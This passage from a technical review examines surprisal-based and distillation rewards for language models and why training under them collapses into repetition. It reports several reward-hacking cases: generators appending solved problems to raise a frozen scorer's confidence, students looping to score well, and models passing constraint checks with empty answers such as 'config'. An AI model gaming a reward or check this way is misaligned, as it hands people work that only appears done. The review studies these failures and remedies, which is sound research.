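Gorbett and Shirazi's experiments are the most direct test of a surprisal reward. They trained small generators on 5,000 prompts, using only a fixed verifier's probabilities as the reward. An *LLM judge*, a language model that compares two responses, preferred the trained generators to their starting checkpoints in all four model families. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse, but their runs were short, and closely related rewards have produced repetitive text after more training.

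### Evidence from fixed answers

The case for this reward began with a study that didn't train a model to improve its answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer questions and checked whether a second model's surprisal was higher when the answer was wrong. In their example, Llama 3 8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gives that year a low probability. Llama's own entropy doesn't reveal the mistake, because Llama is confident in its answer.

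Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Questions | Surprisal under a second model | Generator's own entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.727 | 0.595 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.623 | 0.584 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no supporting text) | 0.750 | 0.779 |

The signal is real but modest, and on trivia the generator's own entropy did slightly better. Another method, which has the second model answer the question itself and checks whether the two answers agree, reached about 0.90 on GSM8K but takes much more computation. When Qwen2.5 7B scored Mistral 7B's answers to TriviaQA, surprisal did worse than guessing, at 0.42. The two models were almost equally accurate on that task, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that the signal fails when both make the same mistakes.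 They also note that surprisal can penalise a correct answer for its wording.

Surprisal could be a weaker guide to correctness during training than these figures suggest. Each figure compares answers to different questions, so part of the signal may come from hard questions, where surprisal is high and mistakes are common. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, which removes any effect of difficulty.

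The term "Cross-Model Entropy" has also changed meaning. In the earlier paper, it meant the second model's average uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token came next. The measure in the table was "Cross-Model Perplexity", and the later training reward called "Cross-Model Entropy" is the negative logarithm of that perplexity.

### From verifier probabilities to token rewards

The verifier gives a log-probability for each of its own tokens. Models from different families split text into tokens differently, so these scores don't correspond directly to the generator's tokens.

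Gorbett and Shirazi solve this by matching characters. If $v_s$ is the verifier's token number $s$, the reward for the generator's token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_s w_{t,s} \ln q(v_s \mid x, v_{<s}),$$

where $w_{t,s}$ is the fraction of the verifier token's characters that fall inside the generator's token. Their example is the word "unhappiness". The generator divides it into "un" and "happiness", and the verifier into "unhappi" and "ness". (The paper prints "unhappy", which doesn't match the spelling.) Two of the seven letters in "unhappi" belong to "un" and five to "happiness". If the verifier's two tokens have surprisals of 2.1 and 0.3 nats (invented figures), the calculation is as follows.

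| Generator's token | From "unhappi" | From "ness" | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| un | 2/7 × 2.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| happiness | 5/7 × 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The total is 2.4 nats under either division. Averaging the overlapping scores instead of adding them would not preserve the total, and would understate the surprisal of words that the verifier splits into many pieces. The division within a word is a convention, since the verifier never computed a probability for "un" alone. Part of the score for "un" depends on letters that the generator had not yet written. Tokens that contain only spaces or line breaks get no credit, so a generator presumably gains nothing directly by printing blank lines.

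The main version of CME then gives each token its own advantage, by comparing it with the tokens at the same position in the other responses:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards at position $t$ across the eight responses to the prompt. This provides more detailed feedback than one score per response, but the responses have usually diverged after a few words, so the comparison is crude. Token 30 of one response might complete "United States" at 0.01 nats, while token 30 of another begins a person's name at 5 nats. The update favours the first token even though both may be good choices in their own sentences. Over many samples such effects should largely cancel out, but with only eight responses they add noise.

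Position-by-position comparison may also limit the reward for very long loops. If seven responses have ended and one continues, its remaining tokens have nothing to be compared with and should have an advantage of zero, provided the code ignores responses that have ended. The comparison would continue if several responses in the same group were long.

Gorbett and Shirazi also describe a simpler *sequence-level* version, which averages surprisal over the verifier's own tokens and gives the whole response one advantage. It needs no character matching, and they recommend it when quality depends on the response as a whole. But averaging gives the generator a more direct incentive to write loops.

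### Results on open-ended prompts

Gorbett and Shirazi took 5,000 training prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with preference ratings for several responses to each, and discarded the responses and ratings. They trained generators of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters for one *epoch* (one pass through the prompts). Beforehand, some generators had only general pretraining, some had also learned from example responses, and others were fully instruction-tuned. Each run fitted on a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor.

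Each model answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of varied instructions, and GPT-5.2 chose between pairs of responses shown in random order. The trained models' win rates against their starting checkpoints ranged from 52.5 to 71.4 per cent, counting ties as half a win. The models used greedy decoding, which is the most likely to produce loops, so frequent loops would probably have lowered these win rates.

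The gains are less surprising for generators that had only general pretraining. Such models often continue a prompt instead of answering it, and an instruction-tuned verifier gives higher probability to text that looks like an answer. Other label-free rewards can have a similar effect. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that a small pretrained Qwen model answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, and that training it on a measure of its own confidence sharply reduced this. A reward for predictable text can therefore make a poor generator less repetitive at first, as the likelihood trap suggests.

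Gorbett and Shirazi also compared CME with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses labelled as better and worse. CME's win rate against DPO was 44.0 per cent, although they describe it as matching DPO. If the comparison used all 805 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.8 percentage points, so a result six points below 50 per cent is unlikely to be chance. CME seems to have come fairly close to DPO without using preference labels, but not to have matched it. CME's lowest win rate over a starting checkpoint, 52.5 per cent, could be due to chance.

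The paper names different models as the verifier in different places; the appendix identifies it as the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. This inconsistency matters for replication because the results depended heavily on the verifier. The appendix also gives detailed settings for only two generators, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

### How much the verifier matters

In a separate test, Gorbett and Shirazi trained against eight verifiers. The best gave a win rate of 70.0 per cent. Another, an untrained network with random weights, still gave 55.8 per cent.

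A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement, so the best verifier produced a gain of 20 points and the random one a gain of 5.8. The 14-point gap is good evidence that a trained verifier's probabilities contain useful information. But the random verifier achieved more than a quarter of the best verifier's gain, so that share may have come from something other than knowledge of language.

Character matching might explain some of this. A network with random weights gives roughly equal probability to every token, so with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, each verifier token would have a surprisal of about 12.4 nats. A word that the verifier splits into three tokens would total about 37.3 nats, compared with 12.4 for a word stored as one. Vocabularies usually store common words whole and split rare ones, so even a random verifier could reward common words if its vocabulary differs from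 the generator's. Repeating the test with a random verifier that shares the generator's vocabulary would show whether this matters.

Training can also change a model even when the reward is uninformative. Gorbett and Shirazi cite earlier work in which random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics models but not Llama or OLMo models. But when Zhao and colleagues trained a general Qwen model with three billion parameters, giving each response a random reward of 0 or 1, its performance fell severely. A random network differs from random rewards because its weights don't change, so it always gives the same text the same score, and a generator can learn whatever pattern those scores contain.

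Earlier work on fixed answers suggests that the best choice of trained verifier depends on the task. On multiple-choice exams, Gorbett and Jana found that surprisal detected errors about equally well whether or not the second model was much more accurate than the first. Models of similar size from different families worked well, probably because they made different mistakes. On trivia questions, a more accurate second model helped considerably. Neither result shows which verifier is safest to train against, because a model can detect factual errors well and still assign very low surprisal to looping text.

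### Rewarding a generator's own confidence

Gorbett and Shirazi contrast CME with RENT, a method that needs no second model. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced RENT in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. It rewards a generator for having low entropy:

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

Here $p$ is the generator's distribution over the next token. RENT measures how concentrated that distribution is, regardless of which token the generator emits, whereas CME measures the verifier's probability for the emitted token. If the generator concentrates its probability on a false statement, RENT gives it a high reward, but CME gives it a low one if the verifier assigns that statement a low probability.

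Confidence can still be a useful reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that reinforcing low-entropy reasoning improved results on reasoning tasks, but warn about overconfidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says that success requires a starting model that already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and whose confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand. With CME, the verifier's confidence must correlate with correctness instead.

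He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards that come from the generator itself. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tuned each method separately.

| Reward | Main failure |
|---|---|
| Product of the generator's token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability of its tokens | Repetition |
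| Negative average entropy, as in RENT | Repetition |
| Self-certainty (how far its predictions are from uniform) | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Agreement with the majority of its answers | Gradual loss of accuracy |

With all five, accuracy rose and later fell. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four epochs. They argue that these rewards mainly strengthen the preferences a model starts with. When they trained separately on each of 25 problems, the model's most probable answer changed between right and wrong in only three. In the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

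The second reward in the table is the closest to CME. It differs from the sequence-level version only in that the generator is its own verifier. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on a small Qwen model, which quickly learned to raise its reward by writing longer responses, and training became unstable. When the reward was the total log-probability instead of the average, a larger Qwen model wrote much shorter responses. Both failures are expected from how averages and totals change with response length.

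However, the scoring model in these experiments changes along with the generator. If the generator starts to repeat itself, the scoring model also gives repetition a higher probability, and so a higher reward. CME avoids this feedback because its verifier never changes. But CME may not be safer, because a fixed verifier also gives the generator a fixed target to exploit.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with *Intuitor*, their method for training on self-certainty. In one run, a frozen copy of the starting model supplied the scores. After about 100 updates, the generator learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score because the frozen model's predictions were very confident on the extra text. Meanwhile, accuracy collapsed and responses became much longer. When the scoring model was updated along with the generator, the generator did not learn to append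 solved problems, and training remained stable.

Later experiments have not always reproduced that stability. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on two other models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to zero. Updating the scoring model may prevent one kind of exploitation, but it doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

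### What an independent verifier can prevent

Gorbett and Shirazi argue that a generator cannot game CME through self-consistency, because the verifier is independent. This is correct in the narrow sense that a response's score doesn't depend on how many other responses agree with it. Suppose six of eight responses give 1942 as the year the United States entered World War II and two give 1941. Majority voting would reward the wrong answer, but CME would reward the right one if the verifier gave 1941 a higher probability.

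Even this protection depends on the two models making different mistakes. If the verifier also gives 1942 the higher probability, CME reinforces the error. Choosing models from different families makes this less likely but can't rule it out, since different families learn from many of the same texts. Mistral and Qwen come from different families, but surprisal still did worse than guessing with this pair on TriviaQA.

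Likelihood inflation only requires both models to find the added text predictable; they don't need to share a mistaken belief. For example, the simple arithmetic in the second, solved problem from the Intuitor experiment is probably predictable for Gemma as well as Qwen, so a verifier from another family might reward the same trick. Stock introductions and restatements of the question are probably predictable for both too.

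Freezing the scoring model is not enough to prevent inflation. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a run in which a bonus for likelihood under a frozen model led to long, repetitive responses of much lower quality. The frozen model was a reference model for the generator, so the experiment doesn't show how much a scoring model from a different family would have helped.

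### Short runs without a KL penalty

Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that a generator could collapse towards the verifier's *prior*, the text to which the verifier generally assigns the highest probability. They did not observe this, but they did not test long training runs.

If the KL penalty's coefficient was zero, as the appendix states, the penalty had no effect in those runs, although the main text says it limited drift towards the verifier. The results would then be more encouraging in one respect, since the generators improved without a penalty keeping them near their starting points. But the runs would provide no evidence that the penalty prevents collapse.

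The number of training updates is uncertain too. One pass through 5,000 prompts with eight responses each produces 40,000 responses. The appendix describes a batch both as 128 prompts and as 128 responses, which would mean about 39 or 313 updates. The larger number seems more likely because the learning rate took 20 updates to reach its peak, which would be about half of a 39-update run.

By comparison, the frozen scoring model in the Intuitor experiment failed after about 100 updates of 224 responses each, or roughly 22,000 responses, so CME probably lasted longer without visible collapse. But CME's 313 updates are less than a third of the roughly 1,000 steps after which He and colleagues saw collapse even with their most stable settings. The tasks, models and learning rates all differed, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Each of Gorbett and Shirazi's runs needed only one graphics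 processor, so continuing a run for four or more epochs would be an inexpensive way to test whether the gains last.

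## Repetition under a fixed teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation is a milder version of the surprisal reward, because its entropy term makes the best possible student a copy of the teacher. Even so, students in several 2026 experiments ended up repeating themselves until they reached the length limit, which their teachers almost never did. Researchers have proposed different causes, and only some apply to a reward based on surprisal alone.

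### How distillation can reward a loop

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a guide from an AI company, describes the usual procedure, which scores each token separately. If $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ the teacher's, each token receives the advantage

$$A_t = \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Thinking Machines used the method to raise an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 training steps. The model had already learned from 400,000 examples.

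The guide calls this reward "unhackable", on the grounds that a student with a low divergence behaves in ways the teacher finds highly probable. But the teacher scores each token given everything the student has already written, including its mistakes. In the guide's own example, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as ordinary arithmetic. The phrases that introduce the mistake score badly, but the wrong final answer doesn't, because it follows predictably from the mistaken reasoning. Similarly, starting a loop may take a few improbable tokens, but every further copy can score well because it is predictable.

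The table compares the two rewards on a word of ordinary prose and a word in a loop. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Distillation advantage | Surprisal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 | −0.92 |
| Loop | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Same loop, after more training | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.01 |

Distillation is milder than training on a surprisal reward in that it favours the looping token only until the student is as confident in it as the teacher. The surprisal reward for that token stays close to its maximum however confident the generator becomes.

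Training can favour repetition even when the repeated tokens have an advantage of zero, because the tokens of an ordinary solution can average less than zero. At any position, the average advantage of the student's tokens is minus its divergence from the teacher, so it is negative wherever the two models differ. Suppose a weak student diverges by 0.1 nats per token over a 1,000-token solution, or 100 nats in all. If it instead produces nonsense that adds 20 nats and then loops, the total is little more than 20 nats. Looping can therefore reduce the divergence of any student weak enough to accumulate more than that on an ordinary solution, whereas a perfect student's divergence is already zero.

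Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) reported early on, in *MiniLLM*, that their students, especially the small ones, sometimes produced repeated phrases that scored highly under the teacher. They reduced this by drawing each token from a mixture of the student's and teacher's probabilities, with a weight of 20 per cent on the teacher. They also found that summing the scores over a response favoured short responses and led to empty ones, so they divided by length.

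### A teacher that ranks loops above other responses

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful run with one that collapsed. Each run lasted 100 rounds, with 256 student responses per round, and included a weak KL penalty for diverging from the untrained student.

In the successful run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model that served as the student. In the other run, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model with only general pretraining. The table shows how all four models performed on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. A response counts as truncated if it reached the length limit of 8,192 tokens for the Qwen pair or 16,384 for the JustRL pair.

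| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Truncated | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

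The Qwen student's accuracy rose while its writing collapsed, so a test that only checked final answers would have recorded an improvement.

To test whether the teacher's scores favoured such text from the start, Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by average advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. Under the JustRL teacher, higher groups had more correct answers and shorter responses, and no group contained severe repetition. Under the Qwen teacher, responses in higher groups were longer, more repetitive and more likely to reach the limit. Accuracy was close to zero even in the top group. The untrained student gave hardly any correct answers, so the ranking mostly sorted wrong ones, and loops ranked above more coherent attempts. Qwen teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

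Some of the top-ranked responses were nonsense. Asked how long a woman's walk takes, the student wrote a few stray characters and then "T 10" more than 2,000 times. Another response repeated ".slfwith" on 2,155 consecutive lines. The teacher would almost never write these strings, but it can predict them well after a few copies because each copy raises the probability it assigns to the next.

A measure that Cui and colleagues call the *selection gap* shows that the student learned this ranking. They took the tenth of the initial responses that the teacher scored highest and the tenth it scored lowest, and measured how much the student's surprisal on each set changed during training:

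$$\Gamma = \Delta s_{\text{lowest}} - \Delta s_{\text{highest}}.$$

A positive gap means training has shifted the student toward responses the teacher scores highly. The gap reached 0.07 in the JustRL run and about 26 in the Qwen run. The collapsed student had therefore moved strongly toward high teacher scores, as we would expect from reward hacking but not from random drift.

The usual training curves did not reveal the collapse, because the loss and the average advantage levelled off as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one. Both quantities measure how closely the two models' predictions match on text that the student has written. The predictions match closely on repeated text because, after ten copies of a sentence, both models predict an eleventh. Responses to the same problem became more alike in both runs, but much more sharply in the collapsed one.

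A student's accuracy can also fall while its loss is falling. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, distilled students only on mathematics problems the students currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations while the divergence from the teacher kept decreasing. The same procedure improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the student did not fail most of the training problems.

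The successful run helps explain why the starting responses matter so much. JustRL's student solved more problems on its first attempt after training, but with enough attempts the untrained student could solve every problem the trained one could. The comparison is biased toward this result because Cui and colleagues drew extra samples only from the untrained student. Distillation apparently changed how often the student gave responses it could already produce. The Qwen student could already produce loops. If the training prompts elicited loops at the 4.2 per cent rate in the table, the first round alone would have contained about 11 of them.

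### Masking truncated responses and warming up the student

If training amplifies loops that the student already produces, removing them from the updates should help even with the same teacher. Cui and colleagues tested this by *masking* every response that reached the length limit, so that it did not contribute to the gradient. The masked run began to develop the same faults as the original run, but then recovered. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of contest problems, on which the untrained student scored 1.44 per cent.

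| Teacher | All responses | Truncated responses masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.16% | 13.24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41% | 10.92% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49% | 13.07% |

With the 4B teacher, accuracy improved even though only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to training. With the 8B teacher, the gain was small, and accuracy fell on two of the four sets. Masking also misses loops that end before the limit. The ".slfwith" response stopped by itself after 6,465 tokens, so it would have stayed in the training data.

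The other remedy was a *warm-up*, in which the student first learns from example responses. Cui and colleagues used a version of the 1.7B model that other researchers had already trained this way. It never collapsed, and it reached 16.38 per cent. Part of that lead comes from starting with a better student, so the score overstates the value of preventing loops. The absence of collapse is stronger evidence, because the warmed-up student rarely wrote the kind of text that the teacher's scores would have amplified.

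Both experiments used small models and mathematics problems, and Cui and colleagues present the remedies mainly as tests of their explanation. A warm-up doesn't always prevent collapse. In another study, student models began to loop even though they had been trained on 33,000 worked solutions before distillation.

### Abrupt length inflation

In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters from two reasoning models, in three pairings. At first, accuracy improved and repetition was close to zero. Then, within about 30 steps, almost all responses began to hit the length limit, and severe repetition rose to between 30 and 60 per cent. Accuracy dropped sharply at nearly the same time. This happened in all three pairings.

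Repetitive tokens received larger advantages than other tokens throughout training, but had little effect while they were rare. After the collapse, they made up about 30 per cent of all tokens, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of the rest. If both averages are positive, repetitive tokens then supplied between 63 and 79 per cent of the total advantage. At the same ratios, they would have supplied less than 1 per cent when only one token in a thousand was repetitive. More repetition gives repetitive tokens more influence on the updates, which produces more repetition. This feedback helps explain why the change was so abrupt.

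As responses lengthened, both models' probabilities for the student's text rose, but the teacher's rose more. Likewise, the looping token in the earlier invented example has a positive advantage because the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student to the loop continuing.

Luo and colleagues proposed *Stable-OPD*, which adds two terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{distillation}} + \lambda L_{\text{examples}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p_{\text{ref}}).$$

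For every training prompt, the examples term trains the student to reproduce a correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Each batch therefore includes some complete, non-repetitive text. The last term is the usual KL penalty.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher in both distillation rows.

| Method | 1.5B student | 7B student |
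|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| GRPO with checked answers | 30.1% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary distillation | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| Stable-OPD | 36.1% | 47.6% |

Stable-OPD improved on ordinary distillation by 7.2 percentage points for the smaller student and 3.8 for the larger. It also kept truncation and repetition low, except for a mild rise late in training with one teacher.

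In a separate test with the 1.5B student and a different teacher, adding only the KL penalty raised accuracy from 28.0 to 29.7 per cent, and adding the examples as well raised it to 35.7. Most of the gain seems to come from the examples. But they also give the student correct solutions that ordinary distillation doesn't provide, so some of the gain may come from extra teaching and not from greater stability. Luo and colleagues didn't test the examples without the penalty. The smaller student scored 4.2 points higher with Stable-OPD than with supervised training on the same pool of solutions, so the solutions alone probably don't explain the whole improvement.

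### When two models end a response differently

A student can also run on because it has learned not to stop. A model ends a response by emitting a stop token, and many models have more than one. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same Qwen pair as Cui and colleagues. The pretrained student normally stopped with a token that marks the end of a document, but its teacher gave more probability to one that marks the end of a turn in a conversation.

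Suppose the student gives its own stop token a probability of 0.8 at the end of an answer, while the teacher gives that token 0.001 and a different stop token 0.9 (the teacher's figures are invented). Both models favour ending the answer there, but the student's token has an advantage of $\ln(0.001/0.8) = -6.7$, so training makes the student less likely to stop. The student can't easily switch to the teacher's token, because it gives that token a probability of about $10^{-11}$ and so almost never samples it. In the experiment, the student's probability of using its own stop token fell from about 0.8 to near zero, and its responses grew toward the length limit.

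Yang, Yu and colleagues first tried letting either token end a response. This made almost no difference, because the student's own token still received negative advantages. They then summed each model's probabilities for all the stop tokens and scored stopping as a single action. In the example, the advantage becomes $\ln(0.901/0.8) = +0.12$, so training makes the student more likely to stop. Scoring stopping this way brought response lengths close to the teacher's for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. It also shortened responses for Llama 3.2, though by less. Checking the configuration files isn't enough, because the two Gemma models list the same stop tokens but tend to use different ones.

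Many of the long responses contained a correct answer near the beginning. On one contest problem, the student gave the right answer after 1,094 tokens and then wrote 7,098 more, mostly repeating a "Final Answer" heading and the answer. Such responses could explain how accuracy can rise during a collapse.

Correcting the stop tokens didn't always prevent responses from running to the limit. Yang, Yu and colleagues also trained students from several stages in the development of K2-Horizon, a seven-billion-parameter model. The student that started from the pretrained stage learned the teacher's preferred stop token, but later in its 400-step run its probability of stopping fell to near zero and almost all responses reached the limit. The same thing happened with the stop tokens merged, and the cause is unknown. Students from later stages already used the teacher's token and remained stable,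 but their runs lasted only 200 steps.

### A loss that scores only some tokens

A third group saw repetition that may come from a shortcut in the loss. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, distilled models that fix bugs in software repositories. Their work histories can exceed 128,000 tokens, and storing the teacher's probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position would be expensive. One version of their method therefore used only the 128 tokens to which the student gave the highest probability. Its loss at each position was

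$$\ell = \sum_{v \in V_K} \frac{p(v)}{Z} \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{v \in V_K} p(v),$$

where $V_K$ is the set of scored tokens, and training treats $Z$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter student, became severely repetitive under this *top-K* loss even as the loss kept falling. It showed no repetition and got better at fixing bugs with the same teacher and a loss that scored only the token the student had sampled.

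The student can lower the top-K loss just by moving probability to tokens that the teacher didn't score. If it halves its probability for all the scored tokens, the weights $p(v)/Z$ stay the same once training recalculates $Z$, but each $\log p(v)$ falls by 0.69, and so the loss falls by 0.69 nats. This is impossible when the loss covers the full vocabulary, because the probabilities must sum to one.

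He, Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an artificial vocabulary of 102 tokens, scoring only the top two. The teacher gave the other 100 tokens a total probability of 10 per cent, and the student initially gave them 20 per cent.

| | Student's probability on unscored tokens | Top-K loss | True divergence from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20.0% | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| After 40 steps with the top-K loss | 45.6% | −0.50 | 0.43 |
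| After 40 steps with the sampled-token loss | 14.0% | – | 0.01 |

The loss improved while the student moved away from the teacher, which shows that the loophole exists but doesn't prove that it caused the repetition. Spreading probability over unlikely tokens should at first make text more varied, and the example doesn't model how a student then settles into a loop. GLM's entropy did rise before it fell, which is consistent with the explanation. The loophole doesn't always cause trouble. A smaller Qwen student trained with the same loss improved from 35.9 to 39.4 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair.

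### Telling the causes apart

Long, repetitive responses look much the same whatever caused them, so reading samples is unlikely to identify the cause. But each explanation predicts different measurements and suggests a change that should remove the problem.

| Possible cause | What to measure | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's scores favour loops | How the untrained student's responses rank | Exclude loops from the updates |
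| The models prefer different stop tokens | Both models' probabilities for each stop token | Merge the stop tokens |
| The loss covers only the top tokens | The student's probability on unscored tokens | Score the sampled token |
| Another reward outweighs the teacher | The relative size of the two gradients | Rebalance the two signals |

The last row comes from *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), which combined distillation with a reward for correct answers. In one run, a small Llama model learned to check its answer over and over. The correctness reward was the same with or without the repetition. The teacher's scores penalised the repetition, but the gradient from the correctness reward was about 10,000 times larger. Rebalancing the two signals stopped the growth in length. A teacher's probabilities can therefore discourage loops as well as encourage them, at least where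 the teacher wouldn't predict each round of checking.

The top-K loophole can't explain the collapses that Cui and colleagues and Luo and colleagues reported, because both groups scored the sampled token. A disagreement between student and teacher over stop tokens is harder to rule out, because Cui and colleagues didn't test for one, and Yang, Yu and colleagues found one in the same pair of models. This disagreement could also explain part of the evidence that the teacher favours loops. A short, complete response includes a heavily penalised stop token, which lowers its average score, while a truncated response has none. A student that has learned not to stop would also assign much higher surprisal to complete responses, which would widen the selection gap.

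Two observations suggest that stop tokens don't fully explain the problem. The ".slfwith" response ended by itself, and with more than 6,000 looping tokens, its high average must have come from the loop. The stronger evidence is that the student recovered after masking removed the truncated responses from training. Masking left mostly responses that ended with a stop token, so it should not have helped if penalties on that token had been the only problem. The warm-up's success fits either explanation, because example responses could teach a student both to avoid loops and to use the teacher's stop token.

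Both causes probably contributed to the collapse in this pair. Repeating Cui and colleagues' run with merged stop tokens would show how much of the collapse remains. The biased reward seems the better explanation for Luo and colleagues' students, because the students had already learned from complete solutions and their repetitive tokens received measurably larger advantages.

Other researchers have blamed a general loss of entropy, or teacher scores that become less reliable further into a response. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also found, in a small artificial experiment, that training was unstable where the teacher was uncertain. These explanations are compatible. For example, a student that has stopped ending its responses will keep writing into the later part, where the teacher's scores are least reliable.

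### What applies to a surprisal-only reward

The biased ranking is the most important finding for CME, whose reward lacks distillation's entropy term. The Qwen teacher's own writing contained no severe repetition, so a verifier that writes well isn't necessarily safe to train against. A better check is to sample responses from the untrained generator, score them with the intended reward, and see whether loops rank near the top. The ranking should compare responses to the same prompt, because GRPO does.

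Scoring tokens separately also weakens the incentive to stop. Yang, Yu and colleagues compared ordinary distillation, which gives each token credit only for its own score, with a version that also counts what follows. They proved that the ordinary version pushes the student toward stopping less strongly, by

$$p_{\text{stop}} \times C,$$

where $p_{\text{stop}}$ is the student's probability of stopping and $C$ is the average future divergence, counted as zero if it stops. The same algebra works for surprisal, with future surprisal in place of future divergence. In distillation, the difference disappears as the student comes to match the teacher. With surprisal it remains as long as the rest of the response is at all unpredictable. Counting the future would do little to end an established loop, though, because the remaining copies have almost no surprisal.

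Disagreement over stop tokens is a risk only if the reward scores those tokens. If it does, and the verifier gives the generator's stop token a probability of 0.001, ending the response adds 6.9 nats of surprisal, while another copy of a repeated phrase adds almost none. CME presumably avoids this penalty, because its character matching ignores stop tokens. The top-K loophole doesn't apply, because CME scores the tokens that the generator produced.

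Masking and warm-up should both be easy to use with a surprisal reward, although nobody seems to have tested them with one. Some of the generators in the CME experiments had already learned from example responses, which amounts to a warm-up and may be one reason they didn't visibly collapse. Short runs are probably not the only reason, because Cui and colleagues' student collapsed within 25,600 responses and each CME run had roughly 40,000, though the comparison is rough. Truncation rates would be most useful for the CME generators that started with only general pretraining, because they are most like the student that collapsed.

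## Limiting the likelihood reward or scoring different text

Unlike masking and warm-up, some methods change the reward itself. They either stop favouring lower surprisal beyond a certain point or score something other than how predictable the generator's text is. Both approaches have worked in experiments, but the first relies on a model that already answers well, and the second needs reference answers or example texts, which a surprisal reward was meant to make unnecessary.

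### Constraint checks and empty answers

The most direct test of likelihood inflation comes from research on instruction following. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues studied prompts that combine a request with constraints that a program can check. One prompt asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and the program checks only the emojis.

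A model can therefore pass the check without answering the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality on one request with no added constraint. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

Training models to pass the check makes such answers more common. Yoon and colleagues rewarded models for the share of constraints they met, using two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without written reasoning, and the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3. On average, the models met the constraints on 44.9 per cent of prompts after training, up from 27.0 per cent, but quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. One trained model explained a Python function with the single word "config", which satisfied a rule against using any word more than five times.

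Bayes' rule shows what the check leaves out. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The program measures whether the response meets the constraints, $p(c \mid y, x)$. It leaves out $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the response given the request alone, which is tiny for an answer like "config". A likelihood reward would add this missing factor, but maximising it brings back the problem of a model's most probable text.

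### What a direct likelihood bonus did

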